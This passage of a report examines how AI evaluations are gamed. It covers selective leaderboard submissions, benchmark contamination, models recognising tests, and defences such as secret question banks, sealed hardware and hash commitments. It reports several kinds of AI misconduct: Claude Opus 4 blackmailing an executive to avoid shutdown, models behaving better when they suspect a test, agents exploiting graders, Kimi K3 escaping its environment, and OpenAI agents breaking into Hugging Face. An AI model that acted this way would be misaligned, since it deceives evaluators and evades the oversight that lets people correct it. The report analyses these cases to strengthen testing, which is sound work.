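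To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where many of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

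Arena disputed much of this in *Our Response*. It said that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the difference between the identical copies' scores was within the margin of error. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes arrived. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard that Arena runs.

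Arena is right that new votes remove the part of the gain due to luck. Real differences between versions remain, and some of these may be in how well a version pleases voters. Arena sees no harm in this, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that Arena's first replies didn't address the main point, which was that companies could submit dozens of versions and leave the weaker scores unpublished. Arena has since said it will mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in, if the developer tested more than ten versions at once.

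Meta's Llama 4 shows how far a company can adapt a model to a leaderboard's voters. In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena's leaderboard. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and the version that people could download was a different one. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In them, it gave long, heavily formatted answers with a lot of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When Arena added the downloadable version, it ranked below several older models. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quoted a user who had found it in 32nd place.

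Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out, and Meta had labelled the model experimental. Arena said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun later told the *Financial Times*, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

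### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and tracks the ability the benchmark measures as part of its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

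The first was that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it had left out.

The second was that models had seen benchmark problems in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, sometimes word for word.

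Faulty tests lower a model's score by rejecting correct answers, while exposure to the official fixes raises it. Exposure helps most on the faulty problems, because a model that has seen the fix can supply the function name that the test requires. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning showed that it had information about a later release of the software, which had introduced the parameter the test required.

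OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. By the time OpenAI audited it, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

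If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. This is partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. Copying may also have contributed. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Exposure in training seems to have been a smaller problem here than in SWE-bench Verified, since OpenAI's earlier check had found fewer and milder cases.

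The clearest evidence of exposure to benchmark questions comes from base models, which have been trained on a huge body of text but not yet trained to act as assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four of them questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, and reproduced a misspelling of "example". It recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek's base model recited 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

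*Benchleaking* then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The leader drops to last place. The adjusted scores are too low, though, because a model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE's score on HumanEval falls from 100% to 3.66% because only six of the problems hadn't leaked. The check can also miss questions that a model has seen but doesn't recite. Benchmark questions circulate widely on the web, so none of this shows that a company leaked a test on purpose. But the DeepSeek and Hy3 results suggest that a developer can keep most of these tests out of its training data.

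The evidence about finished models is more open to dispute. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also compared models' scores on 89 familiar coding tasks with their scores on slightly altered versions. The score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both models may have learned the familiar tasks too well, but the altered tasks may also be harder, and the comparison included no model known to be unfamiliar with the originals.

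On another benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that its instructions did not contain in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One task asked for a four-part vocal harmony, and the model listed, for each voice, the exact range that the hidden test would check. A well-read musician might guess those ranges, so this example is weaker evidence than it looks. *Benchleaking* cites a result by Schaeffer and Räuker that is harder to explain as guesswork. When they edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, the model kept applying the old rule.

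### Comparisons that find little inflation

The usual way to check for inflation is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. In 2024, researchers did this with 1,000 new problems modelled on GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts that some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, but the leading models showed little or no gap. The gaps are hard to interpret, because the new problems may have been slightly harder in some way the researchers failed to match.

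School exams can avoid this problem because thousands of people sit them each year, and their marks show whether the questions have become harder. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compared models' scores on Vietnam's 2025 national exams, which had been public for over a year, with their scores on the unseen 2026 exams. After adjustment for the change in difficulty, the models' drop in score on the new exams was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison covered only ten school subjects, so it could have missed a small effect.

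Strong models may show little score inflation partly because memorised answers can't raise their scores much. A model that would get 97% of the questions right anyway can gain at most three points from having seen the answers. Low inflation on an easy test therefore doesn't guarantee low inflation on a hard one.

### When a low score pays

Evidence from public benchmarks applies well to tests of safeguards, where developers also want a high score, but only partly to tests of dangerous ability, where they want a low one.

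Exposure is the part that carries over least, because leaked answers would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Selective reporting can also keep a model under a capability threshold, because a company can pick its lowest score as easily as its highest. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 50 dangerous tasks, and the threshold is a score of 25%. In a single run, the model will fall below the threshold by luck about 22% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, that score will fall below the threshold about 72% of the time. A company could also do the reverse of what Meta did and submit an unusually cautious version of the model for testing.

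Faulty tests may be a bigger danger here than on public benchmarks. Programmers noticed the faults in SWE-bench partly because scores had stalled and developers wanted to know why. If a biology test wrongly rejects correct answers, the developer gets a reassuringly low score and has little commercial reason to look for the mistake.

### How often models recognise a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, while a simple human baseline scored 0.92.

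The models in that experiment were asked directly whether they were being tested, but a model that can answer correctly may never consider the question during a real test. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead gave models harmful requests and searched their written reasoning for remarks about being tested. With no hints, the 17 models made such remarks in at most 12% of cases.

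They then added hints in three settings. In the first, they told the model in its instructions that it was undergoing a formal evaluation. In the second, they showed it records of its five most recent test questions and suggested that it consider whether someone was assessing it. In the third, they kept those records but falsely told the model that this was not a test. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of safe responses, then the percentage in which the model mentioned being tested.

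| Model | No hint | Told it is a test | Sees records of earlier tests | Sees records, told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 3 / 0 | 78 / 74 | 92 / 97 | 72 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55 / 3 | 100 / 94 | 93 / 55 | 74 / 11 |
| QwQ-32B | 9 / 12 | 40 / 43 | 58 / 60 | 20 / 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 / 6 | 34 / 80 | 7 / 92 | 2 / 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 / 0 | 12 / 8 | 8 / 2 | 5 / 0 |

Most of the larger models became much safer when they had information about the test, while the smallest ones barely changed. But recognising a test does not always affect a model's behaviour. With access to the records, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the test in 92% of cases but still gave unsafe answers in 93%.

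The table also suggests that recognition is only part of the explanation. When Fan and colleagues told Mistral Large that this was not a test, its remarks about testing fell from 97% to 6%, but its safe responses fell only from 92% to 72%. The records showed the model a series of harmful requests and its responses to them, so it may have copied its earlier refusals. The setting that announced the evaluation has a similar weakness, because it told the model what the test was about and how it would be scored, which was effectively an obvious hint to behave safely.

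These models are also well behind today's best, and Fan and colleagues found that larger and better-reasoning models recognised tests more often. In September 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's safety tests. It said that the model voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of the conversations generated by an automated auditor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

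By early 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was hindering outside testing. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no egregious misbehaviour in an early version. But the model's output contained so many remarks about being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

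### What recognition does to the results

Anthropic's study of blackmail by AI models, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), suggests how large the effect might be. In its scenario, a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not control which runs the model considered real. Some versions of the scenario may have been both more convincing and more tempting.

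In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, so the researchers also varied that awareness. Covert actions became less common as awareness increased and more common as it decreased. The fall to 0.4% therefore probably reflects both a real improvement and better behaviour when the model suspected a test, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

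The same doubt applies to improvements between generations of models. For *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 1,000 scenarios designed to bring out deception, sabotage and similar conduct, and banned words such as "test" and "benchmark" from the prompts. Across 11 models, the rate of risky behaviour ranged from 14% to 73%, and newer models often did far better than older ones. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that the newer models may increasingly recognise the tests. The newer models could equally be safer, and a lower rate of risky behaviour is consistent with both explanations.

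Some researchers think the field of scheming tests, which look for models that secretly work against their users, has claimed too much. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK AI Security Institute argued in July 2025 that many of the field's studies relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Defenders replied that the criticism did not apply to every study, and the Institute agreed.

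The way researchers build these scenarios may also make them easier to recognise as tests. The blackmail study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, told Transformer that his team kept closing off the model's harmless options, for example by adding that the chief executive was on a plane and out of reach. Each addition makes the story tidier and less like ordinary work. A control, such as the same story with nothing for the model to gain by misbehaving, would show how much of the behaviour comes from the way the story is told.

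Most of this evidence concerns conduct, where a model that recognises a test tends to look safer. A model that recognises a test of ability can't exceed its actual ability, but it can underperform. Researchers have made models underperform on tests of dangerous abilities that the models still have. There is much less evidence that models do this unprompted in real safety tests.

### Eleven hours or 270

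A model can also try to exploit the scoring system, which makes even its ability hard to measure. METR found this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures ability by a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

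An example with invented numbers shows how the scoring rule can matter this much. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 45 and fails 15. METR fits a curve to results on tasks of many lengths, but in a simplified version with only one length,

horizon = task length × successes ÷ failures

| Treatment of the 45 cheating attempts | Successes | Failures | Horizon |
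|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40 | 60 | 10.7 hours |
| Leave out | 40 | 15 | 42.7 hours |
| Count as successes | 85 | 15 | 90.7 hours |

The highest estimate is also the least reliable. If the model passes nearly all the longest tasks in the test, the curve falls to 50% only at task lengths far beyond those, where METR has few results. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

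Neither way of counting gives the right answer for a safety threshold. A model that cheated hasn't shown it could do the task honestly. But it may have been able to, and finding a flaw in the scoring system can require considerable skill, especially in cybersecurity. If a capability threshold were set at 40 hours, a developer could defend a result on either side of it. To prevent this, whoever sets the threshold would have to decide how to score cheating before seeing the results.

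In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, LatchBio, a company that makes biology benchmarks, reviewed 2,544 attempts by Kimi K3. It found that the model constantly referred to a "grader", even where none existed, and spent much of its effort trying to infer what the test's writer wanted. LatchBio did not notice this in any other model. Chivers reported for Semafor that K3 also escaped its restricted environment during a cybersecurity test, although the answers were freely available on the internet.

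The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during another cybersecurity test, was far more serious. METR investigated and concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hiding the scoring method from a model may therefore lead it to search for the method, and a capable model may do real damage in the process. METR based its conclusion on the agents' messages and reasoning, which may not fully show why they acted.

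### Hidden questions and recognisable tests

Keeping a benchmark's questions and answers secret prevents developers from training on them. It does much less to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, because a model can identify a test it has never seen by its style, an implausible story or the lack of real consequences.

Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of the situations that matter in real use. During testing, it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and normally otherwise. Then

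measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the evaluator measures a rate of 5%. If its successor recognises 95% of them, the evaluator measures 0.5% and may report a tenfold improvement, although the successor behaves just as badly in real use. Asking more questions of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

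Volkswagen's software did something similar when it recognised an emissions test, but engineers had programmed it to do so, so investigators could look for the decision and who was responsible for it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data contain many of them. The developer could then pass a confidential test in good faith with a model that behaves worse in use. To rule this out, an evaluator has to make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work, or look at evidence from the model's real use.

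## Confidential and renewed tests, and what secrecy costs

Developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, so evaluators often keep their questions secret. This is difficult because most AI companies run their models on their own servers, so testing a model there means sending the company every question. Evaluators can limit this exposure in several ways, but the more of a test they hide, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether the test was any good.

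### How a secret test wears out

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) compares AI tests with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The exam board keeps current questions secret, and students can remember only a few of those they have seen. But an AI company can store the full text of every question its servers receive and train its next model on them. If the test measures dangerous abilities, the company could also train the model to fail those questions.

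Even a company that never sees the questions can work out the answers from its scores. Suppose a hidden test has 100 true-or-false questions, and the evaluator reveals only the total score. A company submits a set of answers, then changes its answer to question 1 and submits again. The change in score shows which answer is right. By repeating this for each of the other questions, the company can learn every answer in 101 submissions.

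AI developers normally submit a model rather than a list of answers, so they learn about a hidden test more slowly. But a developer that tests many versions and keeps whichever changes raise the score is still fitting its model to the test. Evaluators can slow this by limiting attempts or revealing only whether the model passed.

Another defence is to write a large bank of questions and draw a random set for each test. If an evaluator draws 100 questions from a bank of 1,000, the average share of the bank that a developer has seen after k tests is

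share seen = 1 − 0.9^k

This is 41% after five tests and 65% after ten, so a developer can use up even a large bank by submitting many versions of its model. Random draws also add chance error to the scores. A model that can answer half the bank will typically score about 5 points too high or too low on 100 questions. An evaluator can reduce this error by drawing a fixed number of questions from each level of difficulty.

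Evaluators can also write new tasks for every test. Truong and colleagues cite a result from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. New tasks take little effort to produce if a computer can generate them. In a contest on AIcrowd, a site that hosts AI competitions, the test items were small neural networks with random internal values. According to *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a thread on the site's forum, the organisers planned to decide the prizes using networks they had not yet generated. They would create these from secret seeds, the numbers that determine a random generator's output.

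Generated tasks protect a test only if they vary in the ways that matter. A model that has learned to solve one chemistry problem will probably solve a hundred copies with different quantities. A realistic test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon needs new scenarios, which take experts a long time to write and check.

An evaluator can retire a test after using it. This limits the value of any leak, but scores on the old and new tests may not be comparable. Exam boards often deal with this by repeating a few questions in both versions, but those questions are then the most likely to leak.

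### Testing in sealed hardware

An evaluator can avoid sending its questions to a company by running the company's model itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software this way, running companies' programs on photographs that it keeps secret, often even after the test is over. A frontier AI developer would be more reluctant to hand over its model, because anyone who copied the files would have the company's most valuable product.

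Some modern processors offer a possible solution. They can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read. A test would work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program to run the test, and both check its code.
2. The processor loads the program into the sealed area and issues a signed statement identifying it.
3. Both sides check the statement. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the questions.
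4. The program runs the test and releases only the score.

The developer never sees the questions, and the evaluator never sees the model's files. But both have to trust the processor's manufacturer. They also have to trust whoever houses the machine, because researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from several processors of this kind.

Sealed testing also makes it harder to investigate a model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says evaluators need versions of the model without its usual safety training, the ability to train it further, and regular discussions with the company's technical staff. An evaluator who receives only a score may not notice that the model failed because a tool was broken. Sealed hardware is therefore better suited to fixed, automatically scored tests than to experts probing a model for weaknesses.

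### Proving that nobody changed the test

If a test is secret, an evaluator could also drop awkward questions or move the pass mark after seeing the results, and outsiders would never know. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can expose such changes.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

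Before the test, the evaluator puts the questions, scoring rules and pass mark in a file and publishes the file's cryptographic hash. After retiring the test, the evaluator publishes the file. Anyone can then compute its hash and check that it matches the one published earlier.

The file should also contain a long random number, or outsiders might be able to guess its contents. An answer key for ten multiple-choice questions with four options each has only 4^10 possibilities, or about a million. A computer could quickly take the fingerprint of every one and see which matched.

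A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the same, but not that the evaluator used it or that the questions were good. A dishonest evaluator could publish fingerprints of ten tests and later reveal only the most convenient one. To prevent this, evaluators could record every fingerprint in a public log and eventually reveal the test behind each one. If a test uses a random draw, they could base it on a number that nobody can know in advance, such as the result of a future lottery.

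Before the UK's AI Security Institute gets access to a model, it writes down and internally approves its methods, scoring rules and the general form of its conclusions. It settles the exact prompts and settings later. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each plan would let outsiders check afterwards that the Institute had kept to it, without revealing the plan beforehand.

### ARC Prize's three sets

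The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that most people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation that runs the tests divides the puzzles by who can see them. These are the sets for ARC-AGI-2, with the numbers from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026):

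| Set | Puzzles | Who sees them | How they could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation | Everyone | They are already public |
| Semi-private | 120 | Companies that run the tested models | A company keeps what its servers receive |
| Private | 120 | A few trusted parties | One of those parties reveals them |

Scores on the private set decide the foundation's annual contest. Entrants submit programs that run for up to 12 hours on machines with no internet connection, so the puzzles never leave those machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest, calls this set "theoretically free from leakage". According to the rules in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025*, the public standings during the contest came from the semi-private set. An entrant who tuned a program to climb the standings could therefore do badly on the private puzzles.

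Leading commercial models are too large for those machines, so the ARC Prize Foundation tests them on the semi-private set over the internet. Its *ARC Prize Verified* policy requires companies to agree not to keep the data. The foundation acknowledges that some puzzles may leak anyway and plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool, though the policy sets no fixed limit on how many versions of a model a company may submit. A company that manipulates its results risks permanent exclusion.

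The foundation looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. A model that has memorised the public ones should do much better on them. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a system tuned on the public evaluation puzzles scored 76.11% on those and 72.9% on the semi-private set. The paper takes the gap of about three points as a sign of limited overfitting.

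However, each set has only 120 puzzles, so small gaps between scores can easily arise by chance. For open-source submissions to ARC-AGI-2, the foundation counts a gap of up to 3 points as good agreement. If both sets were random samples of equally hard puzzles, a system that solved three-quarters of them would show a larger gap by chance more than half the time. The foundation matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should make chance gaps smaller but can't remove them.

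The comparison can also miss a serious leak. A model that had memorised both sets would score close to 100% on each, and so would a model that was very good at the puzzles. The foundation watches for a gap that narrows over time, but either memorisation or greater skill could narrow it.

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small interactive games and relies much more on secrecy. Its public games are only a demonstration, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says they deliberately leave out some of what the private games cover. This protects the test but makes public results less informative. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on the 25 public games, with models released after the games. The researchers hid the benchmark's name from the models but acknowledge that a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or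 behaves.

### FrontierMath and the company that owned the test

FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, shows how a secret test can lose trust without any proof of cheating. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI said its o3 model had scored just over 25%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised after a contractor complained.

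In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the forum post that set off the dispute, Besiroglu said OpenAI had made a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. An OpenAI researcher said the company had neither trained on them nor used them to guide o3's development. No public evidence contradicts these statements, but outsiders could not check them.

A company can benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it. It could try several training methods and keep whichever did best on the problems. One participant in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a discussion on the same forum, doubted that this was a big advantage, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems. That is a good reply to the worry that access sped up OpenAI's research, but it doesn't make the score more trustworthy, because a company that chose its methods using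 FrontierMath would probably do better on FrontierMath than on other maths of the same difficulty.

The 50 held-out problems also gave limited protection. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still receive the text of these problems and lack only the solutions. He wanted Epoch to test OpenAI's model on problems that nobody at the company had seen. A company with the text could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. Withholding the text would have worked for only one test, because the problems would then have been on OpenAI's servers.

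Fifty problems are also too few to reveal moderate cheating. Suppose a model scores 30% on the 250 problems that its developer has seen in full and 20% on the other 50. A third of the higher score might reflect that access rather than ability, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

### What the UK institute publishes now

The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) said it kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish only some of its results. The Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has since become much more open, though more about its tools than its test questions.

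In May 2024, the AI Security Institute released Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its tests. The Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* says that a companion collection now contains more than 200 ready-made tests based on public benchmarks. The playbook also describes the systems behind the Institute's work, including how it isolates models during tests.

The AI Security Institute still keeps its most sensitive questions private. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of more than 30 models and mostly gives combined results. The report's chemistry and biology scores come from two private sets of more than 280 questions each, and it withholds details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". The Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives no details of its work on dangerous uses of science.

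The AI Security Institute is more open about cybersecurity. It has published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by name, including a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks. It also described a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

The Institute therefore now cites misuse as well as manipulation as a reason for secrecy, and the two call for different policies. An evaluator who fears only manipulation can publish a test after retiring it, but a question that would help someone make a weapon may stay dangerous for decades.

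The Institute remains concerned about manipulation. It wants companies to guarantee they won't log its questions, and it is still working out how much to tell them so that they trust its results without learning its full method. So far, it has avoided a legal fight like the Federal Reserve's over its stress tests, probably because it isn't a regulator and can't block a release.

### What outsiders can do with a public threshold

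When a company publishes its commitments, outsiders can accuse it of breaking them. The Midas Project, for example, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without all the safeguards its framework required. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. When xAI missed that deadline in May, the Midas Project pointed it out, and xAI published the new version in August.

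Google was one of sixteen companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their models and be open about how they did it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report. Google had described the first release as experimental and said it was meeting its commitments.

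Accusations were harder to dispute when the promise was more precise. Nobody could dispute that xAI had missed its date, whereas OpenAI argued about the wording of its framework and Google could rely on exceptions in the Seoul text. None of these accusations is known to have stopped a release, but the accusers could make their case only because the companies had published commitments to compare with their conduct.

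*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) argues that companies should publish more before they train a model. They could state how capable they expect it to be, whether it might approach a threshold, how much compute they will use and how much time outside testers will have. Outsiders could then check whether these figures fit together. A company that predicted a modest improvement but planned to use 20 times as much compute as before would have to explain the mismatch. After the release, outsiders could check whether the testers had received the time the company promised.

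Belfield acknowledges that rivals could use this information to estimate a company's costs and release dates, and he would share details of the company's security only with governments. But a rival learning a release date doesn't necessarily make anyone less safe. Companies have a commercial reason to call information sensitive, so someone else should help decide what they may withhold.

Companies also need to know their duties before they spend heavily on a model. A large developer can hire former evaluators to guess what a secret test contains, but a small one may not be able to afford them.

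### How secrecy can protect a bad test

Many people can check a public test for faults. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the SWE-bench Verified problems it reviewed because it could read the problems and their tests. If the benchmark had been secret, it might have kept rejecting correct answers for years. A secret test of dangerous capabilities that rejected correct answers would make models look safer than they are, and their developers would have little reason to complain.

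Secrecy can also hide a lack of effort. An evaluator could run an easy multiple-choice quiz and announce that a model had passed a confidential assessment. Truong and colleagues are particularly concerned about companies that write private tests and also sell services to the developers they rank. An evaluator whose access depends on a developer's goodwill has a similar reason to be lenient.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, suggest a way to expose weak tests without publishing the questions. They would require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the answers. Three of these assumptions are particularly important:

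- The evaluators have considered every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous activity.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

Suppose a company tests whether its model can write a complete laboratory procedure and, when the model fails, concludes that it can't help a novice. Even without seeing any of the test questions, an outside biologist could object that a novice might already have a procedure and need help only when something goes wrong.

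Barnett and Thiergart would stop development if a company couldn't justify its assumptions. They also say many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, so their rule might halt a great deal of work. Even without such a strict rule, publishing the assumptions would let outsiders judge how much a passing score means.

### What a threshold tells an attacker

An attacker learns very little from a general threshold. If a company says it will add safeguards once its model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, readers learn nothing about how to make one. An announcement that a particular model has crossed the threshold is slightly more useful, because an attacker then knows which model to try. If the model is sold publicly, though, an attacker could learn much the same from the company's advertising.

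The details of a test can be much more dangerous. Expert questions and model answers may give an attacker the solution to a problem they were stuck on, and a list of threats may include one they hadn't considered. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart would withhold any assumption that could alert malicious people to a new threat.

Reports on weak safeguards are also riskier to publish than thresholds. The AI Security Institute found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as another's. Its summary describes them only as two models released six months apart, so readers learn that safeguards can improve but not which model to attack.

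### A public line with a hidden test

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions private but making its design public, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. This fits most of the evidence on leaks, and it lets people criticise the test without making it less useful.

However, they would also hide the scoring thresholds, which works better for a leaderboard than for a release gate. A company might publicly promise to delay any model that gives novices "meaningful help" with a weapon, while its evaluator secretly decides that this means solving 60% of the tasks. The evaluator could weaken the rule by raising the figure to 80% without changing the public promise.

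Publishing the pass mark would prevent the evaluator from quietly moving it later. A developer could then use its own tasks to estimate its model's score and aim just below the mark, at 58% for example. But it would have to make the model less capable to get there, unless it knew enough about the hidden questions to fake the result. If the evaluator would rather keep the mark secret, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the mark beforehand, which would at least let others check later that the mark hadn't changed.

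A public threshold with a hidden test is still vulnerable in other ways. A model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test, and a developer may submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. Developers can also learn from a published list of topics which risks the evaluator won't examine.

Disputes would also gradually use up the test questions. A company that fails will want to see the questions it got wrong, especially if the result delays a valuable product, and it may be right that some are faulty. Showing it the questions would spoil them for the next test. The evaluator could instead have independent experts review the disputed questions in private, then publish their decision and the number of faults they found. This would take time and money, and the evaluator would need enough spare questions to replace any that became known.

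## Unannounced and embedded inspection, and rules that look past the line

Secret questions make a test of a model harder to game, but some of the risk comes from how a company runs its models internally. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the weak points were OpenAI's own containment and monitoring. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model over the internet can't see these safeguards. To check them, someone has to look at the logs, try to get past the monitoring software and talk to the people who run it. This work depends less on secret questions than on when the evaluators arrive, what the company lets them see and who pays them.

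### When evaluators come

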